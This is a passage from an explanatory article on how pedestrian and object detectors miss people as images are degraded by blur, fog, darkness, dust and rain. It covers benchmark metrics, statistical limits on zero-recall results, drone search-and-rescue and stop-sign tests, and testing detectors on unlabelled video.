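Here $s_p$ is the score of the box on person $p$. Suppose there are 2,000 test images. In the clean version, the person's box scores 0.90, and 4 false positives in the whole set score at least that high, so detecting this person means accepting 0.002 false positives per image. After blurring, the box scores 0.35. If 1,000 false positives score at least 0.35, detecting the same person means accepting 0.5 false positives per image, 250 times as many.

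In their orchard study, Pezzementi and colleagues considered 0.001 to 0.1 false positives per image a reasonable range for an automated system with suitable filtering of its detections. Their cameras recorded 7.5 images a second, so this range equals one false alarm every two minutes to roughly one a second. By that standard, in the clean images the system can easily detect the woman in the example. After the blur, detecting her would mean accepting nearly four false alarms a second, so in practice the system misses her.

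This measure uses false alarms per image, which mean the same thing for every detector, whereas raw scores are on different scales. It also shows that a person is becoming harder to detect before her score falls below any particular threshold. It doesn't work for a person who has no box at all, because no threshold can recover her, so a tester has to count those people separately.

For the images where moderate blur or haze did the most damage to one detector, the required false positive rate rose by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. These were the worst examples, so they don't show what typically happens. The seriousness of such a rise also depends on the starting rate. A thousandfold rise from 0.00001 ends at 0.01 false positives per image, which is still tolerable, but the same rise from 0.001 ends at one per image. Very low starting rates are also hard to measure, because a single false positive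 among the roughly 24,000 images in the orchard test set is already a rate of 0.00004.

### What an average can hide

A benchmark with 15 degradations at five levels produces 75 scores per detector, and people naturally want one number. Michaelis and colleagues define mean performance under corruption as

$$\text{mPC}=\frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s}$$

where $P_{c,s}$ is the detector's average precision under degradation $c$ at level $s$. Relative performance under corruption is the ratio of this to the clean score:

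$$\text{rPC}=\frac{\text{mPC}}{P_\text{clean}}$$

One standard detector scored 36.3 on clean everyday photographs and averaged 18.2 on the degraded ones, an rPC of 50%. (These scores cover all object classes, not only people.) Michaelis and colleagues also trained the same model entirely on photographs repainted in the style of artworks. Its rPC was higher, at 66%, but it scored only 21.5 on clean photographs and averaged 14.1 on degraded ones. The ordinary version was therefore still better on degraded images, despite losing a larger share of its score. Because a poor detector can have a high rPC, Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC, the average score on degraded images, and ask for the clean score and rPC as well.

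An average can also hide a complete failure. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's results for one detector on the lower-altitude footage, mean recall was 0.89 on clean images and 0.54 over nine degradations at three levels each. In low light, recall was 0.18 at the first level, 0.01 at the second and zero at the third, yet leaving low light out would raise the mean only to 0.60. A detector that found 54% of people in every condition would have the same average but be far more useful in low light.

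The average also depends on which degradations and severity levels the benchmark's designers chose. Three of the 15 degradations in mPC are kinds of noise and only one is fog, so noise counts three times as much as fog. Adding a very mild sixth severity level would raise almost any detector's mPC without improving the detector. Publishing the score for each condition is much safer, with the mean as a convenient summary.

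### Finding nobody doesn't prove a rate of zero

At the strongest darkness level, none of Vinaykumar and Kamasani's three detectors found any of the 337 people in the high-altitude photographs. The measured recall is zero, but a detector that finds one person in 500 could easily have missed all 337 too.

To see which recall values remain plausible, suppose the true recall is $p$ and each person is an independent trial. The chance of finding nobody among $n$ people is $(1-p)^n$. We can look for the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

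$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. For 337 people, the upper limit is 3/337, or about 0.9%.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani's own interval for this result is 0.000 to 0.000. They used the bootstrap, which draws images at random from the test set, with repeats, until it has a new set of the same size, and then recalculates recall. They repeated this 1,000 times. If the model found nobody in any image, every new set also gives a recall of zero. They acknowledge that this makes the interval "degenerate by construction", so the agreement of all 1,000 resamples adds no evidence.

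The 0.9% limit is too low because the 337 people appear in only 101 photographs. People in the same frame share the same light and background, so a detector that misses one will often miss the others. If everyone in a frame were always found or missed together, the test would have only 101 independent trials, and the limit would be 3%.

The results for milder darkness suggest where the true value might lie between those two figures. One detector had a recall of 0.451 there, with a bootstrap interval from 0.365 to 0.540. That interval is about 1.6 times as wide as the one expected for 337 independent people, which would run from about 0.40 to 0.50. The 337 people therefore provide roughly as much information as 124 independent ones. With the same degree of clustering, a detector that found nobody would have an upper limit of about 2.4% on its recall.

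Video makes this worse because the same people appear in many frames. The orchard dataset contains 76,662 labelled images of only eleven people. A confidence interval that treated every image as a new person would be far too narrow.

To support a claim that a detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 independent people and no misses.

Comparing an upper limit on one detector's recall with an estimate of another's can make the worse detector look better. A detector that found one of the 337 people would have a measured recall of 0.3%, lower than the 0.9% upper limit for a detector that found none. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns medical decision makers about this mixing of methods when they use the rule of three to compare treatments.

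These intervals account only for the choice of test images. Retraining the same model adds further variation. Three copies of one detector, trained identically except for the random seed, found 18%, 20% and 23% of people in mild darkness.

### From a test result to a rate in use

A miss rate of 60% in fog doesn't mean that a detector will miss 60% of the people it meets. That depends on how often there is fog. If $w_c$ is the share of people whom the detector meets in condition $c$, and $m_c$ is its miss rate there, the overall rate is

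$$m=\sum_c w_c\,m_c$$

Suppose 95% of images are clear and the detector misses 10% of people in them, while 5% are foggy and it misses 60%. With equally many people per image, the overall miss rate is $0.95\times0.10+0.05\times0.60$, or 12.5%. The same detector would do quite differently elsewhere:

| Share of foggy images | Overall miss rate | Share of all misses that happen in fog |
|---|---|---|
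| 1% | 10.5% | 6% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 24% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 35% | 86% |

The mPC formula is the same kind of weighted sum, with all 75 weights equal to 1/75. Equal weights are reasonable for comparing detectors, but the 75 conditions don't occur equally often on any real road or hillside.

The weights should be based on the number of people in each condition, which the number of photographs only approximates. If fewer people go out in fog and a foggy image contains half as many on average, the overall miss rate falls from 12.5% to 11.3%. Near a school on winter mornings, foggy images could contain more people than clear ones, which would raise the rate. Fog also varies in thickness, so an accurate calculation needs a separate weight and miss rate for each level.

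Datasets are a poor source for these weights because the conditions they show depend on when someone took the photographs. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that the standard search-and-rescue photographs come from calm, clear days, whereas real missions tend to follow floods, fires and storms. A drone team would do better to take the weights from its own mission records.

Miss rates for rare conditions are also hard to measure. Michaelis and colleagues wanted to include real fog in their comparison of weather conditions, but found only 13 foggy images in the validation set of a large driving dataset, so they left it out. Even if a detector had handled all 13 perfectly, its true failure rate per foggy image could still have been as high as 21%.

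Even when each weather condition is weighted by how often it occurs, the overall failure rate is an average over the year. On a foggy morning, a driver's detector misses 60% of people for the whole journey.

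## How many people do detectors miss as images get worse?

The miss rates in the fog example above are invented. Measured rates vary widely, even for one detector on one set of photographs. The detector may find almost everyone in simulated heavy rain and nobody in simulated dusk.

Many published tests report average precision over many classes of object instead of counting people. When that score halves, we know that the detector has become much worse, but not how many pedestrians it missed. *AegisBench* counts people, so the other results are useful mainly for judging whether its findings are likely to hold elsewhere.

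### Two older studies

The 2018 tests by Pezzementi and colleagues used several of the best person detectors of the time, which are now long out of date, so the results are of historical interest. The 1,000- to 100,000-fold rise in the required false positive rate came from one of these detectors, MS-CNN, on the images where blur and haze harmed its performance most.

Michaelis and colleagues supplied averages a year later. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C degradations at five levels to three standard image collections and tested ordinary object detectors on the results. These are the scores of one widely used model, Faster R-CNN, for all object classes together:

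| Images | Clean score | Average degraded score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (everyday photographs) | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes (German streets) | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

The first row isn't comparable with the other two because PASCAL VOC accepts any box with an IoU of at least 0.5, while the others also average over stricter thresholds. COCO and Cityscapes use the same measure, and the detector scores almost the same on clean images from both. It loses far more on Cityscapes when the images are degraded, which Michaelis and colleagues attribute to the many small objects in its street scenes. That seems plausible, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

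Michaelis and colleagues also found that better detectors mostly keep their lead on degraded images, though this depends on which part of the detector was improved. The backbone turns pixels into features, and the head turns those features into boxes. With four increasingly strong backbones, Faster R-CNN's clean score on COCO rose from 36.3 to 41.3, while the drop under degradation stayed between 17.6 and 18.1 points. The drop was roughly constant except under blur. A more elaborate head, used in Cascade R-CNN, added 4.1 points on clean images but only 1.9 on degraded ones. The researchers conclude that a better head can't make up for features damaged by degradation.

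The amount a degradation changes an image's pixels is a poor predictor of how much it hurts detection. Fog and extra brightness alter nearly every pixel but leave edges and shapes in place, and the detector still performed fairly well on them. Impulse noise severely hurt detection even though it alters only a few pixels. Across the 15 types of degradation, the detector did slightly better on those that changed the pixels more.

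In street scenes with synthetic fog, Faster R-CNN's score fell from 36.4 to 30.2 when visibility was 600 m, to 25.1 at 300 m and to 18.7 at 150 m. It lost about half its score at 150 m, even though a pedestrian 50 m away keeps 37% of her contrast in that fog.

### Counting people from the air

Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested three detectors on two sets of search-and-rescue images. HERIDAL contains large, high-altitude photographs of wilderness, with 337 people in its 101 test images. SARD contains frames from lower-altitude drone video of actors playing injured or lost people, with 1,097 people in its 862 test images.

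The three detectors work differently. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object, then examines each one. YOLOv11 predicts all its boxes in a single pass. RT-DETR uses a transformer, a type of network that can relate every part of an image to every other part. Vinaykumar and Kamasani fine-tuned each detector separately on each dataset, using only clean images. They then tested it on clean images and on nine degradations at three levels each, which makes 28 conditions per dataset and 168 across the three detectors and two datasets.

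*AegisBench* is a preprint, and both authors list a high school as their affiliation, so its numbers aren't settled. They are still worth taking seriously because the code and all the results are public, and anyone with a single 8 GB graphics card can repeat the work. The results on clean HERIDAL images are also in line with earlier ones. The three detectors have an mAP₅₀ between 0.785 and 0.835, compared with 0.834 for a published YOLOv5 model, although their recall at the chosen thresholds is about 0.10 to 0.15 lower.

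A bigger question is whether near-copies of some SARD test frames slipped into the training set, which would make the clean recall on SARD too high. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's copy of SARD, which came from an online repository, contains 5,755 images, whereas the original has 1,981. They suspect that successive uploads reused the same file names, and a spot check of images with the same name turned up different frames. They kept all images that shared a name on the same side of the split between training and testing, but near-copies under other names could still have ended up on both sides.

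Averaging the nine degradations at each level gives the following miss rates:

| Detector and dataset | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, SARD | 12% | 23% | 42% | 63% |
| RT-DETR, SARD | 11% | 27% | 49% | 69% |
| YOLOv11, SARD | 11% | 27% | 46% | 64% |
| Faster R-CNN, HERIDAL | 26% | 43% | 62% | 82% |
| RT-DETR, HERIDAL | 21% | 45% | 63% | 81% |
| YOLOv11, HERIDAL | 23% | 47% | 62% | 79% |

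On the lower-altitude footage, the detectors miss about one person in nine in clean images, one in four at the mildest level of degradation, and two in three at the strongest. The three detectors have very similar miss rates, and the choice of dataset affects the rate more than the choice of detector.

The similarity disappears once we look at the conditions separately. This is recall at level 3:

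| Degradation | SARD: Faster R-CNN | SARD: RT-DETR | SARD: YOLOv11 | HERIDAL: Faster R-CNN | HERIDAL: RT-DETR | HERIDAL: YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 0.879 | 0.888 | 0.891 | 0.745 | 0.792 | 0.769 |
| Rain | 0.778 | 0.840 | 0.855 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.056 |
| Glare on water | 0.629 | 0.646 | 0.666 | 0.614 | 0.682 | 0.653 |
| Standing water | 0.489 | 0.459 | 0.495 | 0.326 | 0.472 | 0.398 |
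| Motion blur | 0.398 | 0.329 | 0.478 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Smoke | 0.303 | 0.319 | 0.391 | 0.148 | 0.320 | 0.407 |
| Muddy water | 0.180 | 0.074 | 0.191 | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.163 |
| Firelight | 0.407 | 0.118 | 0.099 | 0.401 | 0.086 | 0.145 |
| Dust | 0.160 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.098 | 0.071 | 0.104 |
| Low light | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

YOLOv11 finds about 977 of the 1,097 people in the clean SARD images, 938 in heavy rain, 429 in smoke, 64 in dust and none in low light.

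A lower threshold would help in some of these conditions. In muddy water on SARD, YOLOv11's recall is 0.19 but its mAP₅₀ is 0.41, so at some threshold it must find at least 41% of the people, presumably with more false alarms. In dust its mAP₅₀ is only 0.11, so a lower threshold would help much less.

### Nobody found in low light

Recall has usually collapsed well before the light falls by 4.5 stops, the strongest level:

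| Recall in low light | 1.6 stops | 2.9 stops | 4.5 stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, SARD | 0.419 | 0.077 | 0 |
| RT-DETR, SARD | 0.260 | 0.013 | 0 |
| YOLOv11, SARD | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN, HERIDAL | 0.451 | 0.110 | 0 |
| RT-DETR, HERIDAL | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| YOLOv11, HERIDAL | 0.047 | 0 | 0 |

Vinaykumar and Kamasani checked two ways the zeros could be misleading. The first is a badly chosen threshold. At 4.5 stops, no detector's mAP₅₀ exceeds 0.010 on either dataset, so no other threshold would give a usable result. Faster R-CNN also has by far the strictest thresholds, 0.96 and 0.99, yet it holds up best in the dark.

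The second is bad luck in training. They trained YOLOv11 on SARD twice more with different random seeds. The three copies differ somewhat at the mildest level, but all three find nobody at the strongest. They didn't repeat this for the other two detectors or for HERIDAL.

Since three such different designs all reach zero, the paper argues that an agency couldn't avoid the problem by buying another vendor's model. I'd put it less strongly, because three detectors are a small sample and all three learned to find people in good light. Retraining on moderately darkened copies recovers a few of the people at level 3, so the training images are probably part of the cause. One of the detectors also found only 2 of 759 people in real night-time drone images, although those images differ from its training images in more than brightness.

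### Smoke, dust and firelight

Dust lowers recall more than smoke does in all 18 comparisons (three detectors, two datasets and three levels), although the two remove almost the same amount of contrast.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulate dust as brown instead of grey, make it patchier, and add coarse grain to imitate particles near the lens. They didn't test these three features separately, so they can't say which makes detectors miss more people.

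Firelight is a much thinner haze than smoke, letting through 58% of the contrast at level 3 instead of 25%, but it turns the whole image orange. On SARD, YOLOv11 finds 39% of people in smoke but only 10% in firelight, and RT-DETR finds 32% in smoke and 12% in firelight. These two detectors seem to depend heavily on normal colours, and brown dust may hurt them for the same reason.

Faster R-CNN doesn't fit that explanation. It finds 41% of people in the firelight and 30% in the smoke, so the colour shift evidently affects it less. But it finds only 16% in the dust, where the main problem is probably the grain or the patchiness.

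If the simulation resembles a real fire, YOLOv11 would do much better in a test that used only grey haze than it would near one.

### Rain and blur depend on the size of the frame

The datasets differ most for rain. At level 3, all three detectors find more than three-quarters of the people in SARD and hardly anyone in HERIDAL. As with motion blur, the cause may well be that the settings scale with the frame size. The simulated rain includes a slight blur, and at level 3 the Gaussian kernel has a $\sigma$ of 0.8 pixels on a SARD frame and 4.8 on a HERIDAL one. The streaks are 19 pixels long on SARD and 120 on HERIDAL, where they are longer than most of the people. The good result on SARD therefore shows that the detectors can handle short streaks with very little blur, but it is limited evidence of how they handle heavy rain.

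The motion blur results can be put on a common scale by sorting them by the length of the smear in pixels:

| Dataset and level | Length of smear | Recall, lowest to highest detector |
|---|---|---|
| SARD, level 1 | 6 pixels | 0.77–0.79 |
| SARD, level 2 | 11 pixels | 0.49–0.61 |
| SARD, level 3 | 16 pixels | 0.33–0.48 |
| HERIDAL, level 1 | 36 pixels | 0.00–0.11 |
| HERIDAL, level 2 | 68 pixels | 0.00–0.02 |
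| HERIDAL, level 3 | 100 pixels | 0.00 |

Sorted like this, the results from the two datasets form one fairly smooth decline. The mildest blur on HERIDAL is more than twice as long as the strongest one on SARD, so blur could explain the poor results on HERIDAL without any effect from altitude. This isn't proof, because the detectors' training and their results on clean images differed between the datasets. Vinaykumar and Kamasani haven't yet repeated the test with blur scaled to the size of the people.

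The other degradations support the same interpretation. For the flood, wildfire and dust groups, which mostly change colour and contrast, the average relative drop in recall differs by less than 0.07 between the datasets for every detector.

### Why the operator doesn't notice

A detector could fail in ways its operator would see, such as misplacing boxes onto the rocks beside people or drawing them all over the image. Glare causes the second kind of failure. Under strong glare, Faster R-CNN reports about three false positives for every four SARD frames, so an operator would soon realise something was wrong.

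In most conditions, boxes disappear, but those that remain closely match the boxes from the clean images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani compared the two sets and found that YOLOv11's average overlap on SARD is 0.98 in the mildest conditions and never falls below 0.78, even where the detector misses almost everyone. The main exception is motion blur on HERIDAL. At the mildest level, YOLOv11 still finds 34 of the people it found in the clean images, but the average overlap for them is 0.62.

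One HERIDAL photograph in the paper contains 18 people. RT-DETR finds 16 of them in the clean version and 7 in moderate dust. Someone operating a real drone in that dust would see seven boxes, each with a person in it, and no sign of the other 11 people. With slightly less light or slightly more dust, she would see no boxes, just as she would if the hillside were empty.

We can work out how much an empty result is worth. Let $p$ be the chance, before the detector runs, that someone is in the frame, and let $r$ be the detector's recall. Ignoring false positives and frames with several people, the chance that someone is there even though the detector reports nobody is

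$$P(\text{person}\mid\text{no box})=\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)}$$

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the missing person is in a given frame. With YOLOv11's recall on SARD at level 3, an empty result changes that chance as follows:

| Condition | Recall | Chance that someone is there after an empty result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.891 | 0.11% |
| Rain | 0.855 | 0.15% |
| Smoke | 0.391 | 0.61% |
| Dust | 0.058 | 0.94% |
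| Low light | 0 | 1.00% |

In clear conditions, a frame with no detections makes the person's presence nine times less likely. In heavy dust such a frame is almost worthless as evidence, and in low light it is worthless. A search team that treats all these frames alike could wrongly cross the area off its map. Flying over the same ground again doesn't help much, because the dust or darkness is still there.

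An attentive operator might notice that false alarms had stopped too. But Faster R-CNN produces only about one false alarm per 26 clean SARD images, so their absence wouldn't seem strange for quite a while.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest using an onboard sensor to measure the light and warning the operator when it is too dim for the detector to work. This seems sensible and cheap. Detecting dust and smoke would require another sensor or an automatic check of the image.

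### Do newer and larger detectors cope better?

Three detectors are too few to represent the whole field. The detection part of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* tests 61 on COCO photographs, from the 2016 version of Faster R-CNN to models from 2024. They include GLIP and MM Grounding DINO, which can look for objects described in words. The scores cover all of COCO's object classes, so they don't show how many people the models miss.

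The benchmark uses a deliberately harsh score, which is each detector's lowest mAP on any of 23 degradations at level 3 (15 flat and 8 that use depth). All 61 detectors do very badly by this measure. Most of the degradations cause a substantial drop without disabling the detectors, and the very low minimum scores come from a few of the depth-based ones. Under sideways motion blur, forward motion blur and depth-based fog, the detectors "seem to completely fail", including the two strongest overall, Co-DETR and MM Grounding DINO.

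This agrees with *AegisBench* on the main point, that a detector can handle most degradations tolerably well and still find almost nothing under a few of them. I would be a little cautious about this result, because when 61 detectors of every age and design all fail on the same images, the images may be close to unreadable. Testing people on the same images would settle this, but the paper doesn't describe such a test. Simulated camera movement may also shift objects away from their original boxes, so a detector could find an object and still get no credit.

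Detectors that score well on clean images also tend to do better on degraded ones, much as Michaelis and colleagues found in 2019. But over the years, scores on clean images have risen faster than scores on degraded ones. Making a model larger helps only moderately. Transformer backbones generally do better than convolutional ones, the older design that combines neighbouring pixels step by step, though one modern convolutional backbone, ConvNeXt-B, comes close to matching them.

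Transformer detectors aren't always more robust than others. In *AegisBench*, RT-DETR, a transformer, has the largest relative loss of the three detectors on SARD in all four groups of degradations, though by small margins. On HERIDAL, it has the smallest loss in the flood group. A team choosing a detector would learn more by testing the candidates on its own images than by checking which ones are transformers.

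### Approaching a stop sign

All of these tests use separate images, but a car gets closer to whatever it has to detect. Even a poor detector will usually find the object eventually, though it has to do so in time for the car to stop.

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology measured how well detectors find stop signs as images get worse. They drove a simulated car towards a sign at 30 miles per hour, ran five detectors on the camera images and averaged the confidence scores. The car passed if the average reached 0.75 before it was too late to stop.

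They calculate the stopping distance in metres as

$$\frac{s\,r}{3.6}+\frac{s^2}{250f}$$

where $s$ is the speed in km/h, $r$ is the reaction time in seconds and $f$ is the friction of the road. With a reaction time of one second this gives about 26 m on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet asphalt.

The tests covered 972 combinations of weather, sun position and obstruction, then 1,056 harsher ones. In many of these, the car passed the test comfortably. Fog and a low sun impaired detection most, especially together, and partly hiding the sign delayed detection even in clear weather. In one clear-weather run where a parked ambulance covered part of the sign, the average score was almost zero at the stopping distance and reached 0.75 only when the car was less than 13.6 m away. At 30 miles per hour a car covers 13.4 m in one second, so it would reach the sign at about the moment it started to brake.

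The scores didn't always rise steadily as the car got closer. On a rainy night, with the ambulance still in the way, the average climbed to 0.68 at 17 m, fell to 0.55 at 14 m and then rose again. A planning system might start to brake and then release the brakes.

The rain results probably make detectors look better than they are, because Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance in every simulated run, even in heavy rain. By their own formula, a car needs twice that distance on wet asphalt, so a detector that barely passes the test in rain would detect the person about 25 m too late.

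They also made two drives with a real car and a human driver, and both times a person stood partly in front of the sign. At 25 miles per hour, all five detectors gave the sign a score of nearly zero at the stopping distance of 19 m. The average score reached 0.75 only at about 13 m. Looking for disagreement between the detectors would not have caught this failure, because they agreed almost perfectly and were all wrong. Adding more detectors therefore didn't solve the problem that the drone operator has with an empty frame.

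This is only indirect evidence about person detection, although in a frame from the slower drive the detectors did put a box around the person who was hiding the sign. The simulator's weather is also simplified, and its camera shows no motion blur at speed. The pass mark of 0.75 is imperfect because detectors use the confidence scale differently, and one that gives low scores to correct boxes lowers the average. Distance and partial obstruction should affect pedestrian detection too, but the specific distances in metres probably won't be the same.

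### Which people disappear first?

A simple calculation suggests an answer. Suppose a person fills a square of $w$ by $w$ pixels, differs from the background by a brightness of $\Delta$, and every pixel has random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Averaging over the $w^2$ pixels divides the noise by $w$, so the person stands out from the noise by a factor of

$$R=\frac{w\,\Delta}{\sigma}$$

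Real detectors don't average this neatly, but the formula shows how the causes combine. Someone twice as far away is half as wide in the image and needs twice the contrast to stand out equally well. In haze, distance also reduces contrast, making that person harder to detect for two reasons. Darkness reduces $\Delta$ and makes the noise relatively larger. Detectors should therefore first miss people who are small, distant or wearing clothes that match the background.

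The evidence on size fits this, but most of it is indirect, such as the larger losses that Michaelis and colleagues found on street scenes. *AegisBench* provides little evidence about size on HERIDAL, where 327 of the 337 people fall in the same size band. SARD has more variety, with 155 small, 789 medium and 153 large people. The public data includes recall for each group, though the paper doesn't discuss those figures.

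Its simulated floods provide some evidence about partly hidden people. At level 3, murky water covers about 39% of the image on average and hides most of what is beneath it. If the detectors lost everyone under the water and nobody else, recall would drop by about 39%. The actual drops are between 40% and 56%. At level 1, where fainter water covers 8% of the image, no detector's recall drops by more than 6%. So most of the losses could be people standing in the water, although the published averages aren't enough to confirm that.

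Children are harder to detect because they are smaller. A 1.1 m child at 20 m looks as tall in an image as a 1.7 m adult at 31 m. So even a detector that performed equally well on children and adults who appear the same size in the image would miss more children than adults at the same distance. A detector trained on photographs with few children might miss even more of them.

The effect of skin tone is harder to predict. In the formula, only the difference from the background counts, and clothes make up most of a person's outline. Someone with dark skin could be harder to see against a dark hedge and easier to see against snow. But a detector may rely on faces and hands more than their area suggests, and it may have been trained on fewer dark-skinned people. Only measurements can show how large such effects are, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani don't break down their results by age or skin tone.

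A tester who wants to measure these differences needs group labels and far more people than an overall recall figure requires. If 100 of the 1,097 people in SARD were children, and the detector found about half of each group in some degraded condition, the standard error of the difference in recall would be about 5 percentage points, so the tester could easily overlook a real gap of 10 points. She should also compare children with adults at the same distance, to see how much more often the system misses children on the street, and with adults of the same height in the image, to see whether children's size explains the difference.

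## How can blurring reveal weak spots in footage nobody has labelled?

All the miss rates so far depend on annotators having marked the people in the images. That is feasible for a few thousand photographs, but a fleet of test cars records far more video than anyone could annotate. Carol Reiley, a co-founder of the self-driving company Drive.ai, estimated that annotating one hour of driving takes about 800 hours, according to MfgRobots' *Unlocking AI Value with Unlabeled Data*, a reworked *EE Times* article. For video at 30 frames a second, that is about 27 seconds per frame. At that rate, a hundred cars recording eight hours a day would need 80,000 full-time annotators.

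The estimate is several years old, and software now does some of the labelling. aiMotive, a subsidiary of the carmaker Stellantis, estimates that its tool cuts the time needed to annotate a typical test drive from a couple of weeks to hours (Automotive World, 2024). *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) found that detectors trained on automatic labels were competitive with detectors trained on human ones. But automatic labels are less suitable for testing, because if the labelling model misses a man in the fog, a detector that also misses him is scored as correct.

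### Running the same video twice

Hologram is a tool that tests a detector on unlabelled video. Edge Case Research, a Pittsburgh company that Michael Wagner and Phil Koopman founded in 2014, conceived it in 2018. Both founders also worked on that year's robustness tests by Pezzementi and colleagues, which used labelled images. Ansys, which makes engineering simulation software, later sold Hologram as part of a product called SCADE Vision.

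Ansys (2020) describes a procedure that goes roughly like this:

1. Take a detector that its developers consider adequately trained, run it on the raw video, and keep the results as a baseline.
2. Blur or sharpen the video slightly. A human should still recognise everything in it.
3. Run the same detector on the altered video.
4. Compare the two sets of boxes frame by frame. Small differences are normal, so the software looks for large ones.
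5. Mark the large differences on a timeline of the drive, so that an analyst can go straight to those frames.
6. Tag the affected objects with possible causes, such as glare, low contrast or a busy background, and look for tags that keep coming up.

A slight blur doesn't change where people are in the frame, so the boxes the model draws on the raw footage can stand in for an annotator's. A detection is weak if it appears in the raw frame but disappears or loses much of its confidence after a slight change. Hologram's timeline shows near-misses in orange and complete failures in red. Ansys calls the red ones "false negatives", which is a little misleading, because without labels the software can't check whether the lost box contained a person.

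Part of Hologram's method for selecting frames is proprietary, but a simple rule illustrates the idea. Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.5, and the software marks a box orange if its score falls by more than 0.2 and red if it drops out altogether. One frame might give these results:

| What is really there | Score, raw | Score, blurred | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman on the pavement | 0.93 | 0.91 | none |
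| Man at a crossing | 0.84 | 0.58 | orange |
| Child beside a parked car | 0.57 | no box | red |
| Reflection in a shop window | 0.55 | no box | red |
| Worker in a yellow vest | no box | no box | none |

The analyst doesn't have the first column until she looks at the frame herself. The marks would lead her to the man, the child and the reflection, but not to the worker.

The timeline can show weaknesses that a single frame does not. Ansys describes an object whose box flickers orange for a few frames before staying green. Someone who looked only at the later frames would conclude that the detector had no trouble with the object.

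### Why a slight blur is informative

If a slight blur removes a box, either its score was already close to the threshold or the detector was unusually sensitive to the blur. In either case, other small differences could also have removed the box, such as the person standing a step to the left or wearing a darker coat.

If the detector's scores for children who look much like the one in the table followed a bell curve centred on 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 24% of them would score below 0.5, and the detector would miss them even in clear images. For people like the woman on the pavement, with scores centred on 0.93, it would miss about one in 100,000. Real scores won't follow a bell curve this closely, and one child's score is only a rough guide to the average for similar children. Still, this difference in risk is why it is worth looking closely at a detection even when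 it was correct.

An analyst could have found the child without blurring, by listing the boxes with low scores. That list would have missed the man at the crossing, because his score of 0.84 looks safe. In the second run, the same blur lowered his score by 0.26 and the woman's by only 0.02.

Blurring can also reveal problems that don't resemble blur. If a worker's yellow vest has already lowered their detection score to just above the threshold, almost any further drop will remove the box, including one caused by a blur that leaves the vest yellow.

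The type of change affects which people appear in the marked frames. Blur hurts detection of small figures most, so those frames will contain many distant people even if distance isn't the detector's main weakness. Repeating the comparison with a slight change in brightness would help to separate the effect of blur from the detector's own weaknesses.

### Do unstable boxes go with errors?

Ansys says that large disturbances predict missed detections, but gives no figures. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence from a test of a similar idea on cars and trucks. The method makes nine mildly altered copies of each image, with changes such as blur, noise and brightness. For every pair of copies, it matches the boxes that overlap with an IoU above 0.5 and averages the overlaps. The image's consensus score is the mean over all pairs, so a detector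 with steadier boxes scores higher.

One test ran two detectors on 1,000 driving images to check whether the one with the higher consensus score also had the higher F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and, unlike the consensus score, needs labels. The detectors' F1 scores differed clearly on about 360 images. Their consensus scores also differed clearly on 130 of those, and the detector with the higher consensus score had the higher F1 on 124 of the 130, or 95%. For three other pairs of detectors, the two measures agreed on 91%, 89% and 73% of such images.

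The 95% is higher than a user should expect in practice, because picking out those 130 images requires labels. Without labels, the user would also get clear preferences on about 160 images where the detectors' F1 scores don't meaningfully differ.

This evidence also supports Hologram only indirectly, because the consensus score mostly measures whether boxes stay in the same place. The score averages over matched boxes, so if blur removes one of two boxes and the other stays put, the score may not fall. Manoharan and colleagues also tested how much the number of detections varies between copies, a simpler signal that is closer to looking for lost boxes. It agreed with F1 on 46% of the images kept for that comparison, no better than chance. The detector's average confidence did little better, at 55%. Counting boxes is cruder than following each one, so the result for counts doesn't refute Hologram's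 approach, but it suggests that the matching has to be done carefully.

### The people in yellow

The best-known failure associated with Edge Case Research is an early perception system's trouble detecting people in bright yellow. Koopman writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that his team found the problem, and that the system had "apparently not been trained in rain or in construction zones", where people wear yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests. He says this type of system had learned to treat anything yellow as a road sign.

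Ansys is more definite, saying that a detector that reliably found pedestrians on a city street missed a construction worker because its training data contained no neon yellow vests. Koopman's "apparently" seems the better wording. Neither Ansys nor Koopman says that blurring led to the discovery, so the case is weak evidence for the two-run method. It does show why a group of failures is more useful than a single one. A detector might miss one worker because of an odd pose or a shadow, but if it does poorly on many people who have little in common except yellow clothing, a developer knows what to investigate.

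A cause also has to recur to be found this way, because a situation that occurs only once in the footage won't form a group. Koopman argues that driving involves a huge number of situations that are each very rare but together pose a serious risk.

### How an analyst can name the wrong cause

The analyst needs to tag a random sample of stable detections as well as the weak ones, for comparison. Suppose 60% of the weak detections are people standing in front of trees. If 60% of the stable detections are too, the figure is no evidence that trees make people harder to detect.

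Even a real difference can mislead her, because possible causes tend to occur together. Yellow vests mostly appear in construction zones, along with cones, barriers and machinery. Imagine she tags 1,000 people and counts the weak detections in each group:

| | Yellow clothing | Other clothing |
|---|---|---|
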